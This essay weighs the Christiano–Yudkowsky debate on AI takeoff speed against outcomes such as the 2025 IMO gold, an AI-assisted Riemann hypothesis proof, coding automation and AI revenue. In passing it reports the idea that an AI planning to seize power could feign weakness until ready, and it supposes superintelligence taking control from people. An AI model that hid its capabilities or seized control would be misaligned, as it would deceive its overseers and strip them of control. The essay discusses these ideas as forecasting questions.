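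Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. Its first algorithms might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Developers would run those early versions on enormous clusters and probably combine them with language models, which would make progress more continuous with earlier trends. He also doubted that having a simple core means a method can be developed quickly. A 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, yet developing such models took many years of research.

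Byrnes agrees that weaker versions will exist but expects them to look unimpressive, because language models will already do everything those versions can. He also doubts that parts of a brain-like system would improve a language model. Another commenter objected that evolution can only build a brain through changes that are useful one at a time, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate advances, each of which would give researchers a somewhat smarter AI. A further reply was that copying differs from evolving, since engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it gradually. This reply resembles Soares's point about search engines and weakens the objection.

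The field's shift to language models is one partial test. In 2019 many researchers expected AGI to come from agents such as DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered games by trial and error. Greenblatt said the shift caused no huge break in benchmark scores or similar measures, though he accepted that language models had not developed continuously from such agents. The example supports his case less than it might, because a new method can break a trend only on a task that people were already measuring, and MuZero played games and was never the leading system on language tests.

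Scott Alexander takes a related view in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay aimed at people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted t years a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance within the next three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. Companies have already built the computing power they would need to scale up such an advance. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would most likely start wherever language models stop improving and continue at the same rate.

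Reasoning models fit the first half of that forecast better than the second. They started less than a year ahead of the old trend, but then progress on the ECI more than doubled in speed. They were also an addition to language models, so they provide little evidence about the case Byrnes has in mind, in which someone builds a system separately and from scratch.

Byrnes has compared today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a less sudden future than the one in Byrnes's essay. The older Go programs already played well, so if the analogy holds, language models will first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new paradigm will then need a year or two and vast computing power to overtake the best people.

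## Did AI pass slowly through the human range and change the economy first?

"Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity" makes no forecast on either part of this question. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* had already addressed the economic part with its output test, but Yudkowsky gave his own expectations only later. In an online conversation in September 2021, he and Christiano looked for predictions they disagreed on, with limited success (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

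Christiano expected AI to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". Coding assistants would start out crappy, become slightly less crappy, and eventually speed up programming a great deal. AI would also gradually automate AI research, at some point doubling the whole field's pace and perhaps doubling it again six months later. By the time anyone was close to AGI, companies would have invested trillions of dollars, and AI revenue would probably be in the trillions too.

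Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to stay on trend until everyone suddenly died, and his main reason was regulation. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so a cleverer designer would add little to output. An AI able to end the world would not need permission. He therefore called the trillions Christiano expected from AI "pretty darn prohibited".

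Yudkowsky and Christiano both hedged their forecasts. Yudkowsky could imagine AI earning trillions from some product that regulators failed to stop, and would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal by 2031 without being AGI. He was more confident about what happens after AI has begun to improve very rapidly. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds. He also said his forecast would be wrong if AI had remade the solar system by 2025.

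Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted craziness at the end but nothing unusual beforehand, which left little to check. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander summarized another reason Yudkowsky had for thinking the early signs might be missing: an AI planning to seize power could pretend to be weaker than it was until it was ready.

### The Olympiad bet

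In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one concrete difference between their forecasts. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a six-problem contest for high-school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

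Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, so the result could not count for much. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally might afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1, in Christiano's favor. Christiano later backed away from recommending this calculation because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

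In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the gold threshold. Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO had certified Google's result. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its answers.

Christiano had set the terms for a Manifold prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and submit a single proof for each problem. Partial credit would not count, but a company could grade its own answers if its conclusion looked defensible. Both systems solved five problems completely under the students' time limits, without outside tools. The mathematician Terence Tao warned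 that undisclosed methods make such results hard to compare with students' scores, since a team could, for instance, make many attempts and submit the best. But Christiano's terms allowed an AI to choose among its own candidate proofs. A commenter under his post reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

The event Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen. Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest in 2025. In 2024, two specialized Google systems had solved four problems, but people first translated the questions into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

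The medal also made progress look more sudden than it was. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. In May 2025, Google had already reported solving a problem rated 30, and its specialized systems had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch concluded that the new models' main advance was in reliability, since they had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors on five of the six. Most years the contest has two hard problems, and in such a year the same models might have missed gold.

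Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on timing, but the way AI reached gold looks more like what Christiano had described. AI had been approaching this standard for at least a year, and a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems. Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and by less if the hardest problems remained unsolved. But he had also said that the bet's outcome would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer.

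### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

AI progress had surprised forecasters for years. In July 2021, the median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2043, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The forecast had moved to 2029 a year later, and to 2026 by July 2024.

After the medals, mathematicians still disagreed about what would come next. Reuters' *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* cited an expert who thought AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called it an open question whether skill at school mathematics would carry over to research. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, said there was no clear sign that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis.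 Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas Litt had recently solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017.

Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

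These dates mark out two intervals:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores 12% on the AIME, a US high-school contest | Gold standard at the IMO | About 15 months |
| Gold standard at the IMO | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 16 months |

In the first interval, models took more than a year to improve through the range of good high-school students, which supports Christiano's view of how AI would progress. The date supports Yudkowsky, however. Christiano wrote before the 2025 contest that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

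The second interval also favors Christiano if the alternative is a leap lasting days or weeks. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a fast local rise in AI capability as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. No AI has started building such a ring, and AI was well past a cow's intelligence years before the proof.

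But comparing the two intervals supports Yudkowsky's view. AI took about as long to get from a weak contestant's level to a strong one's as it took to get from the best students' level to solving a problem that no mathematician had solved in 167 years. If the upper part of the human range were very wide, the second step should have taken much longer. The comparison is rough, because different companies built the systems, their spending rose, and Alpöge helped with the proof.

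Mathematics is also a favorable case for AI, because its answers are unusually easy to check. AI has moved through the human range more slowly in other work, and the two leading models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Christiano's forecast, which was about "many tasks", holds up better across human work as a whole than in mathematics alone.

### The distance from "village idiot" to "Einstein"

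Yudkowsky has conceded part of this argument. In essays from the 2000s, he used a chart that placed a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side on a line of intelligence, with a chimpanzee well below both. In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the last few years had shown the chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and partly blamed youthful idealism.

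He also defended himself by saying that his peers had clearly bet against him on this matter, presumably in the Olympiad bet, and that he had won. He said the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is short in the history of a field but very long for anyone who expected the crossing to take an afternoon.

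Readers on LessWrong then disagreed about what the chart claimed. One took Yudkowsky to be admitting a mistake about how long AI would need to get from one level to the other. Another objected that the chart was about how much room there is above human intelligence, which the speed of recent progress does not address. The first reader withdrew the criticism, but Yudkowsky joined the discussion to say that it was correct and that he had been wrong about how long AI would need.

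The chart has no labeled axes, so it can support either reading. It may still be right about how similar human brains are in design. A former MIRI employee remembered a much stronger claim from those years, that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Nothing like that has happened so far.

Another commenter argued that the slow crossing was specific to language models, which reach a roughly human level quickly by imitating human writing and then have to be pushed further by hand. A system that learned without imitation might still pass through the whole range in one training run. On this view, the old expectation failed for the first kind of AI to arrive but could still hold for a future kind. A critic replied that measured progress had not slowed since the period when companies were rapidly scaling up imitation.

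### Coding and AI research

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano differed most clearly over coding. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that wrote programs from instructions. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level and expected further jumps. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still nearly useless, and expected it to improve smoothly.

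Five years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Some of its projects would once have taken a team a long time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, supervising Claude by himself. AI assistants became more useful over several years before reaching this point, as Christiano had expected. This counts less against Yudkowsky than it may seem, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

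AI also does a growing share of the laboratories' research, though well short of all of it, which fits Christiano's forecast of gradual automation. When Christiano raised the idea of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world, but he did not want to be definite before he understood what Christiano meant.

AI's share of the code is also a poor guide to how much faster research is going. Suppose programming takes half of a research team's time, and the rest goes to other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the team moves about 1.8 times as fast. AI could therefore write nearly all the code and still fall short of the doubling Christiano had in mind, which he specified had to include all such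 bottlenecks.

### Revenue and investment

Christiano guessed that income from Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. A product that earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled its income every year would earn $320 million in 2026.

The AI industry has grown far faster. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Revenue that grows twelvefold in a year doubles about every three and a half months. This tests the guess about Codex only indirectly, because a different company earned the money and not all of it came from coding. But even if coding tools brought in only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, they would have earned $1.7 billion in one quarter,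 several times what Christiano's curve gives for the whole year.

Growth was also uneven, at about 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third, which implies revenue of roughly $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion. Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on any product's income taking a big jump, he would choose a lightly regulated one, such as Codex. Revenue that more than doubles in three months is closer to such a jump than to a steady yearly doubling. But it still passed through all the intermediate amounts, and did so before AGI, as Christiano's broader argument required.

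The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. With one company committing that much, Christiano's trillions of dollars in cumulative investment no longer look far-fetched. Revenue is still far below the trillions he described, so Yudkowsky's "pretty darn prohibited" claim has not been fully disproved. But the evidence weakens his reason for it, because regulation has not stopped AI companies from earning large sums, although much of that money came from software, where he thought regulation mattered least.

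Christiano's worst economic forecast was about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. He expected competitors to erode its very high markup and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. One company's shares are weak evidence about AGI, but the error matters because his argument relies on competition to stop anyone from getting far ahead in a field where a lead is very valuable.

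### Why the output test is still open

None of this is yet visible in world output, which has kept growing at about 3% a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion at an annual rate, or about 0.06% of a world economy of roughly $115 trillion. Another twelvefold rise would bring it to about 0.7%. Revenue understates what customers gain, but an industry can grow very fast for years before it has much effect on world output.

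Neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling in Christiano's test has happened, so the test has not yet favored anyone.

However, timing is now a problem for slow takeoff. If output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. If the four years start in 2027, growth of 19% a year would complete the doubling at the end of 2030. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 and doubles output within a year, or takes control away from people, that would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own definition, unless growth had risen sharply almost immediately.

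The label would obscure much of what he got right. Before superintelligence arrived, people would have seen AI write most software at the leading laboratories, prove famous conjectures and attract enormous investment. He had argued that such things would come first because weaker systems are already valuable. But his test also requires those systems to spread through the whole economy, which takes time, either because of regulation, as Yudkowsky expected, or because businesses are usually slow to change. The sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time weaker systems have to double economic output.

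Christiano himself was cautious about growth. In the comments on the Olympiad bet, he told Yudkowsky there was a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, clearly caused by automation. Four such years would raise output by at least 46%, whereas a doubling requires 100%.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on one earlier sign, world output growing by 10% in a single year. Christiano thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. But he said that if AI had become so widespread that growth reached 10%, he would feel relatively good about accepting it as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.
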